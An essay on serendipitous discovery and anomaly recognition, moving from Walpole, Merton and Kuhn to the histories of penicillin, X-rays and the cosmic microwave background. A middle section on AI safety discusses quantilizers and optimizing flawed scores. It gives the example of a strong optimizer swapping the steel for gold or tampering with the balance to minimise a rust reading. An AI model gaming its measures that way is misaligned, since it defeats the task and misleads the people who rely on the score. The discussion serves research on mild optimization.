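# Serendipitous discoveries and the recognition of anomalies as a route to breakthroughs

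## What counts as a serendipitous discovery, and why it bears on optimization

A serendipitous discovery is a valuable finding that begins with an observation its discoverer was not seeking. Penicillin, X-rays, the cosmic microwave background and pulsars are the usual examples. In each case, someone working on another question noticed a result that did not fit and investigated it. Sociologists, historians and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about how such discoveries happen and how much chance contributes to them. The subject now also matters to designers of artificial intelligence, because it bears on how much a system must search before it finds anything new.

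The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter to Horace Mann of 28 January 1754, which The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) reprints. While looking through an old book of Venetian arms, Walpole had found a badge that linked two families. This reminded him of a "silly fairy tale" about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they had not set out to learn. In his example, the princes work out that a mule blind in the right eye has gone ahead of them, because the grass has been eaten only on the left of the road, where it was worse. They came across the grass by accident but needed sagacity to infer the mule's blindness from it. Walpole added that finding something you are looking for does not count.

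*Fortune and the prepared mind* (Morley and de Rond, 2010) retells a longer version in which the animal is a camel, and the princes also deduce that it limps, lacks a tooth and carries butter and honey. They describe it so well that the owner accuses them of stealing it. For Morley and de Rond, the observation may be mere chance, and the observer's response makes it serendipity.

Louis Pasteur made much the same point in 1854: "In the fields of observation chance favours only prepared minds." He was talking about the Danish physicist Oersted, who saw a compass needle swing beside a wire that carried a current (Yaqub, 2017, *Serendipity*). According to *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014), the serendipity scholar Pek van Andel found that Pasteur wrote in the manuscript that chance favours only *some* prepared minds.

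The American sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the word "serendipity" into social science. He described a "fairly common" pattern in which a researcher comes across a datum that is unanticipated, anomalous and strategic. According to Corneli and colleagues, these terms mean that the datum is a by-product of work on something else, conflicts with theory or established fact, and has implications that point towards new theory. Merton thought Walpole's condition too narrow for science. He and Elinor Barber wrote a history of the word in 1958, but it was not published until 2002 in Italian and 2004 in English, according to The Skeptic's review of the book, *The Travels and Adventures of Serendipity*. They found only 135 printed uses of the word in the two centuries after Walpole.

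### The event, its recognition and its follow-up

In an invented case, a graduate student in a corrosion laboratory is comparing paints for ships. She hangs forty small steel plates in jars of salt water, thirty-nine painted and one bare, and weighs them every week. The bare plate is there to show how fast unprotected steel rusts, but after three weeks it has not rusted.

The clean plate is the unsought event. The experimenter could replace it and start again, as many people would on a busy day, but she finds it odd enough to put the jar aside. This is recognition, which means noticing an anomaly (a result that departs from what the observer's theory or experience predicts) and judging it worth pursuing. The follow-up is the work that establishes, explains and exploits the anomaly. She checks that she didn't use stainless steel by mistake, then puts a new plate in a new jar with some of the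 same water, and it stays clean too. A microbiologist finds a bacterial film on both plates. Eighteen months later, the two of them can grow the film on purpose, explain how it keeps oxygen off the metal, and use it to protect a steel pile in a harbour.

If the plate had come from the wrong drawer, the clean surface would have been an artefact, an odd result caused by a fault in the instrument, sample or method. Any weeks she spent on it would have gone into a false lead. If a student elsewhere had seen the same thing a year earlier and tipped the jar down the sink, that would have been a near miss. Up to the third week, she did only what any student in that laboratory would have done.

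### Four types and four mechanisms

People use the word "serendipity" for episodes that have little in common. Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples. He sorted them by whether the researcher was working on a defined problem and whether the finding solved that problem or a different one. This gives four types, which he names after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

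| Type | The search | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a problem | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner wanted proteins from bacteria for immunization, and found that yeast extract without living cells still turns sugar into alcohol |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | After a decade of trying to make rubber stand up to heat, Goodyear let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
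| Bushian | No particular problem | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, in a general programme on sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which led him to saccharin |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask that shattered but held its shape; he later learned of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass |

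The boundaries of serendipity and its types are not sharp. Goodyear seems to have discovered vulcanized rubber with no plan at all if we consider only the moment by the stove, but the ten years before it make him plainly Mertonian. Walpole would not have counted the discovery as serendipitous, because Goodyear found what he was looking for. A definition based on whether the observation was unplanned would include it, because Goodyear wanted better rubber but never meant to heat it.

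Yaqub describes four mechanisms that produce serendipity, and thinks each is necessary to some degree but none is likely to be enough alone. Serendipity is theory-led when a developed theory makes the deviation stand out. Judah Folkman already believed that tumours need new blood vessels to grow, so his team recognized the significance when a stray fungus stopped blood-vessel cells from multiplying in a dish. Serendipity is observer-led when it depends on who is watching and on their habits and tools. Some 500 people heard the 1912 lecture at which William Ramsay made newly discovered gases glow, and as the story goes, only Georges Claude saw that the gases could be used in lamps he could sell.

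Error-borne serendipity arises from mistakes and loose procedure. Many biologists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, and careful ones always kept the room lighting the same. Kelner and Dulbecco left their plates sometimes near the window and sometimes not, and so found that daylight changes the survival rate. Network-emergent serendipity depends on other people. Peter Agre kept finding an unwanted protein in his blood-group tests and thought it was a contaminant until his haematology professor suggested that it might be a channel through the cell membrane.

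Some of these stories may be inaccurate. Merton suspected that many of the anecdotes people sent him were exaggerated or apocryphal, and Yaqub required only that an example be plausible. In Yaqub's collection, the types and mechanisms look statistically independent (chi-squared 10.82, p = 0.28), but a test on unverified anecdotes is weak evidence. The taxonomy helps to distinguish different kinds of cases, but it doesn't show how common each kind is.

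### No anomaly without an expectation

A 2004 review of Merton and Barber's book in American Scientist describes the basic puzzle. Finding exactly what you were looking for is hardly a discovery, but if you have no idea what you are looking for, you cannot tell when you have found it.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn writes that discovery starts when a scientist becomes aware that nature has violated an expectation, continues through a period of exploration, and ends when theory has changed so far that the odd result is now expected. On this view, a result is anomalous only relative to background beliefs. A steel plate that stays clean in salt water is strange only to someone who knows how fast steel rusts there. More precise knowledge can reveal smaller deviations, which is why Kuhn thought that routine science is so good at finding novelty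 even though it does not aim at it.

The same background can also hide anomalies. Kuhn's best example is oxygen. In the 1770s chemists had a standard test for the "goodness" of air: they mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water, and measured what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and chemists expected from experience that any other gas would leave more. When Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier tested oxygen, both got a residue close to one volume and concluded that they had a kind of air. The test, with its fixed proportions, could not show them the difference. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide, and almost nothing was left.

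Kuhn saw something similar in an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who flashed playing cards at people for gradually longer periods. A few cards were altered, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people promptly identified the altered cards as normal ones, with no sign of puzzlement. With more time they grew uneasy, and then most of them suddenly saw the trick, though some never did. Even at forty times the average exposure needed to recognize normal cards, people misidentified more than a tenth of the altered ones. Kuhn offers this as a schema for discovery, or perhaps only a metaphor. It should not be taken as evidence about working scientists, but it does show that people can miss an anomaly in plain view even when they are trying to look.

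The philosopher Samantha Copeland argues in *On serendipity in science* (2019) that a discovery can be called serendipitous only once the value of its outcome is known. For example, the psychiatrist John Cade saw that lithium made guinea pigs lethargic, but this observation became the first step of a discovery only after lithium turned out to treat mania.

Recognizing an anomaly is not enough to make a discovery serendipitous either. Copeland retells a case that Bernard Barber and Renée Fox documented in 1958, in which two researchers, Thomas and Kellner, separately noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both found this interesting and worth following up, but only Thomas carried on far enough to learn what the enzyme papain does to the cartilage of the ear. Barber and Fox list several obstacles, including a shortage of rabbits, assumptions about cartilage and the pull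 of other projects. Copeland calls Kellner's missed discovery "serendipity lost", and remarks that such cases are hard to find because people rarely publish the discovery they did not make. This makes it risky to reason from the famous successes, since we can't tell from them how often an ordinary scientist encounters a valuable anomaly and lets it go.

### Ordinary actions and exceptional noticing

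This bears on a problem in AI safety. A system that pushes hard on an imperfect measure of success may find actions that score very well but are useless or harmful. One proposed remedy is to keep the system close to what people normally do. A base distribution gives the probability that a trusted source, such as ordinary scientists, would take each possible action. In the corrosion laboratory, weighing the plates has a high probability, changing the salt concentration a moderate one, and replacing the steel with gold almost none. Conservative sampling draws actions from that distribution without pushing towards extreme scores. Strong optimization searches so hard for the highest-scoring action that the one it selects would be extremely rare under the base distribution. A strong optimizer asked for the lowest possible rust reading may well replace the steel with gold or tamper with the balance.

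*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the danger of optimizing a flawed score in a toy model with five possible outputs, small enough to calculate exactly. The average true value under the base distribution was 0.3085. Optimizing one flawed score first raised the true value to about 0.666, but further optimization lowered it to 0.398. With a second flawed score, the true value fell from the start, so staying near the base distribution does not fully protect against this.

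A quantilizer is a compromise between imitation and maximization. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It picks an action at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by estimated value. With q at 0.1, this is like listing a thousand things that scientists might do next, in proportion to how often they would do them, crossing out the 900 that look least promising, and picking one of the rest at random. With q at 1 it is imitation, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes maximization. Taylor showed that the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

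If a breakthrough came from ordinary actions and only the noticing was exceptional, as with the student and her jars, could a mildly optimizing system reach it?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers out of models trained on human text, argues that a system that draws a single action from the distribution of what good people would do is very unlikely to take over the world. It is just as unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in that distribution. Drawing more samples and keeping the best increases both the system's power and its danger. MIRI also expected agents of this kind to find fewer extraordinary strategies, and so to bring less benefit as well as less risk.

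A theorem in *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It concerns systems that choose experiments by what those experiments will reveal within a fixed number of steps. If a low-cost route to the answer needs an instrument that takes one step more than that to build, the system assigns no value to any stage of building it. The system chooses an expensive direct measurement instead, and the excess cost can exceed any multiple of the lowest possible cost. The proof does not apply to plain imitation, since people do build instruments that take a long time to become useful, and an imitator would copy them. A quantilizer with a short-sighted score could still filter those actions out.

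The opposite expectation starts from the difference between an action and its result. Finding a rust-proofing bacterium is rare under the base distribution, even though hanging a steel plate in salt water is not. X-rays are a historical example. Kuhn argues that if Roentgen's equipment produced them, other experimenters with similar equipment must have been producing them for some time without knowing it. On this view, the improbable part comes from nature, so a system could act like an ordinary laboratory and use its unusual ability to decide which results deserve a second look.

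Van Andel thought a computer could at most alert a person to the unforeseen, because once someone can program serendipity, it is no longer serendipity. Corneli and colleagues agree that nobody can produce serendipity on demand, but they think good design can make a system more likely to notice and use an accident without human help.

The two expectations differ on what belongs in the base distribution. Ordinary scientists also throw jars away, and a system that copied them faithfully would do so at the same rate. The hopeful view therefore requires a system that recognises anomalies much better than ordinary scientists do but otherwise acts as they do, including during the months of follow-up between a clean steel plate and a protected harbour. A recogniser that ranks surprises by their promise also relies on a score, which may be as flawed as any other.

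## Penicillin, from the contaminated plate to the drug

Penicillin is the usual example of how a breakthrough can come from ordinary work and careful observation. In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, noticed that bacteria were dying around a mould on one of his plates. No one showed until 1940 that the mould's product could save an animal from a lethal infection. The mould that manufacturers eventually relied on came from a melon.

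### The 1929 paper

Fleming (1929) describes the accident in three sentences of *On the Antibacterial Action of Cultures of a Penicillium*. He was studying variants of staphylococcus, a common cause of boils and infected wounds, and had left some culture plates on the bench. He opened them from time to time to examine them, which could let in microbes from the air. Around one large colony of mould, the staphylococcus colonies had turned transparent and were dissolving, a process called lysis.

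The rest of the paper describes Fleming's follow-up experiments. He grew the mould in broth at room temperature and found that after a week or two the broth stopped many disease-causing bacteria from growing. He called the filtered broth "penicillin", a name that now refers to the active compound. A good batch still worked on staphylococci when he diluted it 800-fold. It had no effect on typhoid and several other intestinal bacteria, and it killed slowly, taking more than four and a half hours even at thirty or forty times the strength needed to stop growth. Unless he neutralized the penicillin, it lost most of its power within two weeks.

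Fleming then tested five other kinds of mould and eight strains of Penicillium to see whether they also held bacteria back. Only one of the Penicillium strains did, and it looked exactly like the one from the contaminated plate. A bacteriologist who picked a green mould at random would therefore probably have found nothing. However, Fleming also wrote that his particular Penicillium was "not uncommon in the air of the laboratory", so he may have been less lucky than the tests suggest.

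The mould broth seemed harmless. A rabbit tolerated 20 cubic centimetres injected into a vein as well as it tolerated plain broth. Fleming suggested that doctors might apply the mould broth to infected areas or inject it into them, but he only worked out a laboratory use in detail. A few drops on half a plate cleared away most of the other throat bacteria, which let him find the influenza bacillus that many doctors then blamed for flu. He and a colleague tried this on swabs from 25 nurses.

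### A plate that others could not copy

*The Penicillin Myth* (Blake, 2025) describes a biological problem with the familiar story. A growing bacterium constantly cuts open and rebuilds the mesh of its cell wall. Penicillin disables the enzymes that make the last links in the mesh, so the cutting continues without repair until the wall gives way and the cell bursts. A cell that isn't growing doesn't rebuild its wall, so it survives. By the time a colony is big enough to see, most of its cells are mature or dead, and penicillin should have very little effect on it. Yet Fleming described grown colonies fading away.

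Others tried to repeat what Fleming saw. In 1944 Margaret Jennings, a member of the Oxford penicillin team, spread purified penicillin over grown staphylococci and saw no change. In 1955 the pharmacologist D. B. Colquhoun found that the mould either did not grow on a plate full of staphylococci or grew with no visible effect on them. In 1965 the pathologist W. D. Foster dropped penicillin crystals straight onto colonies, which were also unaffected. If the mould is given several days' start on the bacteria, the result looks just like Fleming's photograph. But no trained bacteriologist would knowingly sow bacteria on a plate that already had a large mould on it.

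Fleming is supposed to have found the plate on 3 September 1928, when he came back from holiday, but the first entry about the mould in his notebook dates from 30 October and describes a planned experiment. He had put a mould spore on a plate, let it grow into a colony, and then planted several kinds of bacteria near it. In 1944 he called the photographed plate the original one, but admitted he found it hard to reconstruct his thinking after fifteen years. According to the Science History Institute, he sometimes said he had seen bacteria dissolving and sometimes said he had seen a zone where none had grown, and these two effects need quite different conditions.

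### Hare's cold spell

Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had worked in Fleming's department in 1928, took up the puzzle in 1964. In his 1970 account, the mould and the bacteria reached the plate at about the same time, Fleming did not incubate the plate, and cool weather held the bacteria back while the mould grew. Staphylococci grow fastest at 37 °C and barely grow at 12 °C. The mould grows best at about 25 °C but still grows well enough when it is cooler.

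Blake describes how Hare tested this on his own bench during a cold, wet spell, when the room was between 16 and 18 °C. He could see the mould after two days, and after four it was 10 millimetres across. By the end of the fifth day, the staphylococcus colonies near it were small and transparent, and those further off were large and opaque, as in Fleming's photograph. The method worked reliably as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Hare then looked up the London weather for 1928. A heatwave had lasted from 10 to 27 July. It broke on the 28th, and over the next nine days the maximum rose slightly above 20 °C only twice. This cool spell fell within Fleming's holiday.

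Recent work supports the biology. For *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp*, Ichikawa and Ishibashi (2026) set out to make a plate like Fleming's to show to pharmacy students in Yokohama. They spread staphylococci on a plate, immediately put Penicillium in the middle, and kept it at 20 °C for five days. A clear zone appeared, with dissolving colonies around its edge. The zone was smaller at 22 and 25 °C, and the mould did not grow in one day at 35 °C. Their test was easier than Fleming's accident, because they started with a piece of growing mould rather than a stray spore, and they found that smaller amounts of mould gave smaller zones.

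Hare thought the discovery was almost entirely luck. So did Fleming's biographer Gwyn Macfarlane, whose list of seven coincidences is given in *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* (Sand, 2019). In Macfarlane's account, a rare mould landed on a plate that Fleming happened not to incubate and left undisturbed while he was away. The weather was first cold and then warm. Fleming looked at the plate, saw nothing of interest and discarded it, but the disinfectant didn't reach it. When his former assistant Merlin Pryce visited, Fleming picked the plate out of the tray to show him and this time saw something of interest.

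Several of these links are less remarkable than they seem. Gerberi (2024) writes in *Alexander Fleming* that Fleming deliberately left the plates out for about a month to see how room temperature affected the colonies, though the Science History Institute says he meant to incubate the plate. A colleague quoted in The New York Review of Books's review of Macfarlane's biography recalled that Fleming habitually kept old cultures for two or three weeks and looked at each one before discarding it, so the second look was partly routine. The mould may have been rare in London but common in that building, because one floor down the mycologist C. J. La Touche was growing moulds from the homes of asthma patients without hoods to contain the spores. As a reader of Blake's essay objected on the website of its publisher, Asimov Press, the cold spell certainly happened, so it can't count against Hare's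 account, however unusual it was.

### Root-Bernstein's search for lysozyme

Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist at Michigan State University, proposed a rival account in 1989 that starts from an earlier discovery of Fleming's. In 1921 Fleming cultured his own nasal mucus during a cold, and about two weeks later he noticed that bacteria near the mucus had dissolved. The cause was an enzyme, which he named lysozyme. Over the next several years he and his colleagues looked for it in tears, egg white, snail slime, flowers and the secretions of some fifty species from London Zoo.

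In Root-Bernstein's version, the mould was one more thing for Fleming to test. It had a weak effect on bacteria that lysozyme dissolves, which was hardly worth recording. On 30 October he ran a better experiment that included staphylococci, which lysozyme does not harm, and was surprised that they would not grow near the mould. In this account, the famous photograph shows a plate he made later as an illustration. Cafini and Alou (2006), in *30 de octubre de 1928, una fecha clave en el diario*, point out that Fleming sent the penicillin paper to a journal where he had published on lysozyme, because both lines of work concerned the search for antibacterial substances.

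Blake favours this account because it requires only that Fleming and his colleagues misremembered a forgettable plate. The reader on Asimov Press replied that if Fleming had been testing moulds for lysozyme, he ought to have left notes on some of the others, and that one secondary account places his tests of other moulds after penicillin. Fleming's own results strengthen this objection, because if seven of eight Penicillium strains had no effect, a search through moulds should have produced a run of failures first. But Fleming often did not record negative results. Hare complained in 1982 that the notebooks had long gaps and lacked some experiments that Fleming was known to have done. Blake had not been able to see the notebooks, and the question is still open.

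Fleming's bench work was ordinary bacteriology, whether Hare or Root-Bernstein is right about the discovery. If Hare is right, the plate was a rare event that Fleming could not have arranged, and he was not looking for antibacterial substances that summer. The discovery would then be Walpolian in Yaqub's terms, because the search was aimed at a different problem. Root-Bernstein's account would make it Mertonian and much less improbable, since someone who keeps testing odd materials against bacteria will eventually find one that works.

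### Moulds and bacteria before Fleming

Hare argued that if simple contamination of a plate were enough, somebody would have discovered penicillin while Fleming was still a child. By 1881, when Fleming was born, at least four British researchers had seen moulds hold back bacteria, though in liquids, and more people saw it before 1928. Lalchhandama (2021) collects most of the cases in *History of penicillin*.

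| Observer | What happened | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| John Burdon-Sanderson, 1870–71 | Liquid with tufts of Penicillium stayed free of bacteria | He was studying how decay starts and missed the importance of the mould |
| Joseph Lister, 1871–77 | Mould held back bacteria in urine, and an extract seemed to cure a nurse's infected wound | He was unsure what the extract was and did not publish |
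| William Roberts, 1874 | Bacteria would hardly grow in liquid full of Penicillium | He published, and the finding was forgotten |
| Vincenzo Tiberio, 1895 | Moulds from a well killed cholera and other bacteria | The work got no attention |
| Bartolomeo Gosio, 1896 | A crystalline extract of Penicillium acted strongly on anthrax bacteria | He was looking for the cause of pellagra, and this was not it |
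| Ernest Duchesne, 1897 | Mould juice protected guinea pigs from typhoid | His institute ignored his thesis, and he fell ill |
| André Gratia and Sara Dath, 1924–27 | Extracts of a mould-like microbe killed staphylococci, and Gratia reported cures | Few people took notice, and the samples were lost |

The physicist John Tyndall came closest to an experiment on mould's effect on bacteria. Foster and Raoult's *Early descriptions of antibiosis* describes how he exposed a hundred tubes of hay, turnip and beef infusion to the air in October 1875. After eight days, all but thirty contained mould. Where the mould was thick, the bacteria had died or gone dormant and sunk to the bottom. Tyndall thought the layer of mould was cutting off their oxygen, a sensible explanation that gave him no reason to look for a chemical in the liquid.

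These were near misses with antibiotics in general, but it is much harder to say how many involved penicillin. Biologists at the time labelled almost any green *Penicillium* as *P. glaucum*, so nobody can now tell which species they had. Duchesne's mould must have made something else, because penicillin does not work against typhoid. Gosio's crystals were mycophenolic acid, which doctors now use to suppress the immune system. Even so, the table is evidence against the idea that the decisive event was unusual weather in London. Fleming's particular pattern of dissolving colonies may well have been rare, but moulds that stop bacteria from growing were common enough that people reported them repeatedly over half a century.

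Fleming's own colleagues also dismissed the plate. Hare was in the next laboratory when Fleming brought it round. He wrote that he and the others "merely glanced at it", took it for another of the curiosities Fleming was always turning up, and forgot about it. Their judgement was reasonable, since Fleming himself used to warn that an odd appearance would usually be a false alarm, even as he advised people never to ignore one.

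### The neglected decade

Fleming pursued the mould only up to a point. *C.G. Paine and the Earliest Surviving Clinical Records of Penicillin Therapy* (Wainwright and Swan, 1986) records that Fleming tried the broth on a colleague's infected sinus in January 1929, and it did not help. He then lectured on penicillin to the Medical Research Club, under the title "A medium for the isolation of Pfeiffer's Bacillus", and nobody asked a question. In May he told a medical meeting that a woman's ulcers had begun to heal within days of treatment, but he never wrote up the case.

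Two young doctors tried to extract the active substance for Fleming and found that it soon lost its strength. Animals injected with it excreted it in their urine in under two hours, but it needed about four hours to work. A contemporary compared this to "filling a bath with the plug out", according to The New York Review of Books.

Fleming injected his broth into healthy animals but never gave it to infected ones, although Macfarlane calculated that it was strong enough for such a test to succeed. Goldsworthy and McFarlane (2002), in *Howard Florey, Alexander Fleming and the Fairy Tale of Penicillin*, attribute the omission to the general belief that any chemical able to kill microbes inside the body would poison the patient. The Science History Institute suggests that Fleming expected cures to come from the body's own defences and so thought of penicillin as something to put on wounds. Ernst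 Chain, who later purified penicillin, believed that the experiment hadn't occurred to Fleming.

Cecil Paine, a young hospital pathologist in Sheffield, got further with patients, using mould sent by Fleming, his former teacher. In 1930 and 1931 he treated eight people with crude broth. It failed in all three cases of beard infection but cleared up four of five eye infections. One patient was a baby who had spent three months in hospital with gonorrhoea in both eyes. The staff started penicillin on 25 November 1930 and recorded both eyes as clean a week later. Paine found the broth frustratingly variable, moved to another job, began studying childbed fever and never published his results. He later called himself "a poor fool who didn't see the obvious". In about 1932 he had told his new professor, Howard Florey, about the work, but Florey took no apparent notice.

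The mould survived because Fleming kept growing it, for twelve years according to the National WWII Museum (2017), and because he sent it to anyone who asked, as *The Discovery of Penicillin* recounts. One culture went to the pathology department at Oxford, where Miss Campbell-Renton kept it growing for ten years.

### Oxford and Peoria

Florey moved to Oxford in 1935 and hired Chain, a biochemist who had fled Germany. Florey suffered from chronic indigestion, which had led him to study mucus and, through it, lysozyme. Chain worked out how lysozyme attacks bacteria and then went looking for similar substances. He collected about 200 papers, some as old as Pasteur's, and Fleming's was among them. Chain mistook penicillin for a kind of mould lysozyme. A careful reading would have prevented this, because Fleming had reported that penicillin dissolves in alcohol, and proteins such as lysozyme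 do not. By Wainwright and Swan's account, Chain was at first more attracted to another substance, gramicidin, but Florey insisted on penicillin.

Medical opinion had also changed. Fleming and Paine had seen a broth that killed microbes as a possible antiseptic. From 1935 onwards, the sulphonamide drugs showed that a chemical could fight bacteria inside the body without killing the patient, so by the late 1930s researchers could see the same broth as a possible drug.

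Chain and his colleague Norman Heatley overcame penicillin's instability with freeze-drying, a new technique in which they froze the solution and removed the water as vapour. Their extract was at most one part in three hundred penicillin. In May 1940 Florey injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and gave the extract to four of them. The next day those four were healthy and the others were dead.

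A person needed about three thousand times as much penicillin as a mouse, which meant processing 2,000 litres of broth. Florey's team turned the laboratory into a factory and grew mould in hundreds of hospital bedpans. British firms would not commit to large-scale production, so Florey went to the United States in 1941.

Much of the work there took place at a government agricultural laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its staff added corn steep liquor, a by-product of starch-making, to the broth, which raised the yield about tenfold, and they looked for moulds that would grow throughout a deep tank instead of as a skin on a shallow dish. They also collected new strains, the best of which came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market. According to a timeline in The Spokesman-Review, it yielded 200 times as much penicillin as Fleming's species. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution then irradiated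 a descendant of this mould with X-rays, and a group at the University of Wisconsin treated the best of the resulting mutants with ultraviolet light. Both groups tested the survivors and kept the most productive. Output rose from about 250 units per millilitre to about 500 and then about 900, where a unit is a standard measure of the power to stop staphylococci.

American companies had made 2.3 million doses of penicillin by the Normandy landings in June 1944. By 1945 they were producing 100 kilograms of the pure drug a month, enough for all the Allied wounded.

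### How much of this was hard search

All the work on penicillin up to 1931 was ordinary. Fleming left plates out, looked at them before throwing them away, grew a contaminant in broth, tested it on the bacteria he had on hand and kept the culture alive. Paine put some of the broth on infected eyes. Other bacteriologists did similar things every week, and Fleming's willingness to spend months on a spoiled plate was the most unusual part.

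The missing mouse experiment was also ordinary, since Duchesne had done something very similar in 1897. It is the best evidence in the story for the hopeful view that ordinary actions and better recognition could be enough. Crude broth could also have done more good than it did. Wainwright and Swan list doctors who used it in the 1940s, while the purified drug was scarce. One pair cured a woman dying of blood poisoning, and another doctor treated fourteen cases of the beard infection that Paine had failed to cure, all successfully. But these doctors already knew that penicillin worked, which made it much easier to persist with a variable broth.

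Chain's reading was a mild form of selection. He gathered a couple of hundred reports, picked out a few and, with Florey, chose one to start with, partly for a mistaken reason. Systematic screening of soil microbes later used the same approach on a far larger scale.

The purification and first scale-up took difficult, directed work. The Oxford team knew exactly what it wanted and kept going where others had failed, including Fleming's two helpers and the biochemist Harold Raistrick, who had tried in the early 1930s. The team processed 2,000 litres of mould broth in bedpans, which few pathology departments would have chosen to do. Actions drawn at random from what bacteriologists did in the 1930s would probably have produced more papers like Fleming's and more cures like Paine's, but might not have produced a usable drug for a long time.

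Researchers in Peoria and the laboratories that followed repeated mild selection many times. If a researcher keeps the best one in a hundred strains, breeds variants from it, and does this three times, the rounds together amount to a selection of one in a million. The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm loosens in the same way, from a hundred times that of the base distribution to a million times. Such strong selection did little damage in this case because moulds that scored well in the test really did make more penicillin.

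## X-rays, the cosmic microwave background and pulsars

Penicillin took about fifteen years and a wartime industry to become widely useful. Follow-up can be much faster in physics and astronomy. Wilhelm Röntgen published on X-rays seven weeks after he discovered them. Jocelyn Bell and Antony Hewish submitted their paper on pulsars about five months after Bell noticed an odd mark on a chart. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson puzzled over the cosmic microwave background for about a year, but spent most of that time on other measurements. All of them relied mainly on equipment they already had, so these cases are a better test than penicillin of whether ordinary actions and good recognition are enough.

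### X-rays

Cathode rays are streams of electrons that travel through a nearly airless glass tube when a high voltage is applied to it. They were a popular subject of research in the 1890s. According to Nautilus, Röntgen, who worked in Würzburg, wondered whether they could pass through glass. He used standard equipment. *On a New Kind of Rays* (1895) lists a large induction coil and a vacuum tube of Hittorf's, Crookes's or Lenard's type, each named after a physicist who had worked on such tubes before Röntgen.

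Röntgen had wrapped the tube closely in black paper and completely darkened the room. Paper coated with barium platinocyanide, a fluorescent chemical, still lit up near the tube, and he could see the glow from two metres away. The wrapping blocked sunlight and ultraviolet light. Cathode rays could not explain the glow either, because air absorbs them quickly. One centimetre of air removes at least 95 per cent of them, according to Lenard's figures, which Röntgen quotes.

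How Röntgen came to notice the screen is uncertain. His paper begins with the finished demonstration. Glasser (1931), who dates the discovery to 8 November 1895, found that authentic facts about it were already hard to get thirty-five years later.

Röntgen traced the glow to the tube, then placed objects between it and the screen. A book of a thousand pages did not stop the rays, nor did thick blocks of wood, but 1.5 millimetres of lead almost did. When he held up his hand, he saw the shadow of its bones on the screen. He confirmed many of the observations on photographic plates, so that they did not depend on his eyes alone. Even a strong magnet did not bend the rays, although magnets bend cathode rays. When he used a magnet to move the spot where the cathode rays hit the glass, the X-rays came from the new spot.

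Ultraviolet light was harder to rule out. In one test Röntgen laid metal stars on the far side of a photographic film, and the film darkened over three of the metals, as if they had reflected the rays. He repeated the test with aluminium foil between the film and the stars, because aluminium blocks ultraviolet light but lets X-rays through. The images appeared again. He concluded that if X-rays were ultraviolet, they would be a very strange kind, and suggested that they were longitudinal vibrations in the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. He had established the effect but explained it wrongly, since X-rays are electromagnetic waves like light, with much shorter wavelengths.

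Kuhn argued that other laboratories must already have been producing X-rays before Röntgen discovered them. This is consistent with Röntgen's paper, which warned readers not to leave boxed, unexposed photographic plates near the tube. The most likely sign of an earlier encounter is therefore a spoiled plate. The physicist George Thomson told Kuhn of one such case, in which unexplained fogging had put William Crookes on the track of the discovery.

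Brewminate's *Full Exposure* describes how Arthur Goodspeed of the University of Pennsylvania was experimenting with a Crookes tube near some coins and unexposed photographic plates in February 1890. One plate developed with a shadowy shape. Goodspeed complained to the supplier and filed the image away.

Both stories are weakly documented, since Kuhn's is second-hand and the other comes from Brewminate, a popular history site. There is even less support for the claim that Philipp Lenard narrowly missed discovering X-rays. Röntgen's list shows that a Lenard tube could produce them, but not that Lenard saw any sign of them. If the stories about the plates are true, the mistake was easy to make, because photographic plates can spoil for many ordinary reasons and the supplier must often have been to blame.

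### The cosmic microwave background

The cosmic microwave background is faint radio noise that reaches the Earth from every direction, left over from a time when the whole universe was hot. Penzias and Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were not looking for it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, Wilson (1978) describes how in 1963 they took over a 20-foot horn-shaped antenna that the company no longer needed for satellite work. They planned to scan parts of the Milky Way and measure the brightness of several standard radio sources that other observatories could use for calibration. Later, at a longer wavelength, they hoped to detect a halo of radio emission around the galaxy. They started at 7.35 centimetres, where the halo should have been too faint to matter, so a reading of zero would show that the equipment worked.

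Penzias and Wilson used unusual equipment for a routine calibration. The horn picked up very little from the warm ground and was more directional than other radio telescopes of the day, as Physics Today's *…and to Penzias and Wilson for 3 K cosmic background* (1978) explains. Its amplifier added little noise. Penzias had also built a "cold load", a reference source in liquid helium whose temperature he could calculate. Radio astronomers usually measured a source and subtracted the reading from a patch of sky beside it, which removed the equipment's noise but also any radiation that came equally from all directions. With the cold load, Penzias and Wilson could compare the sky with a known temperature instead.

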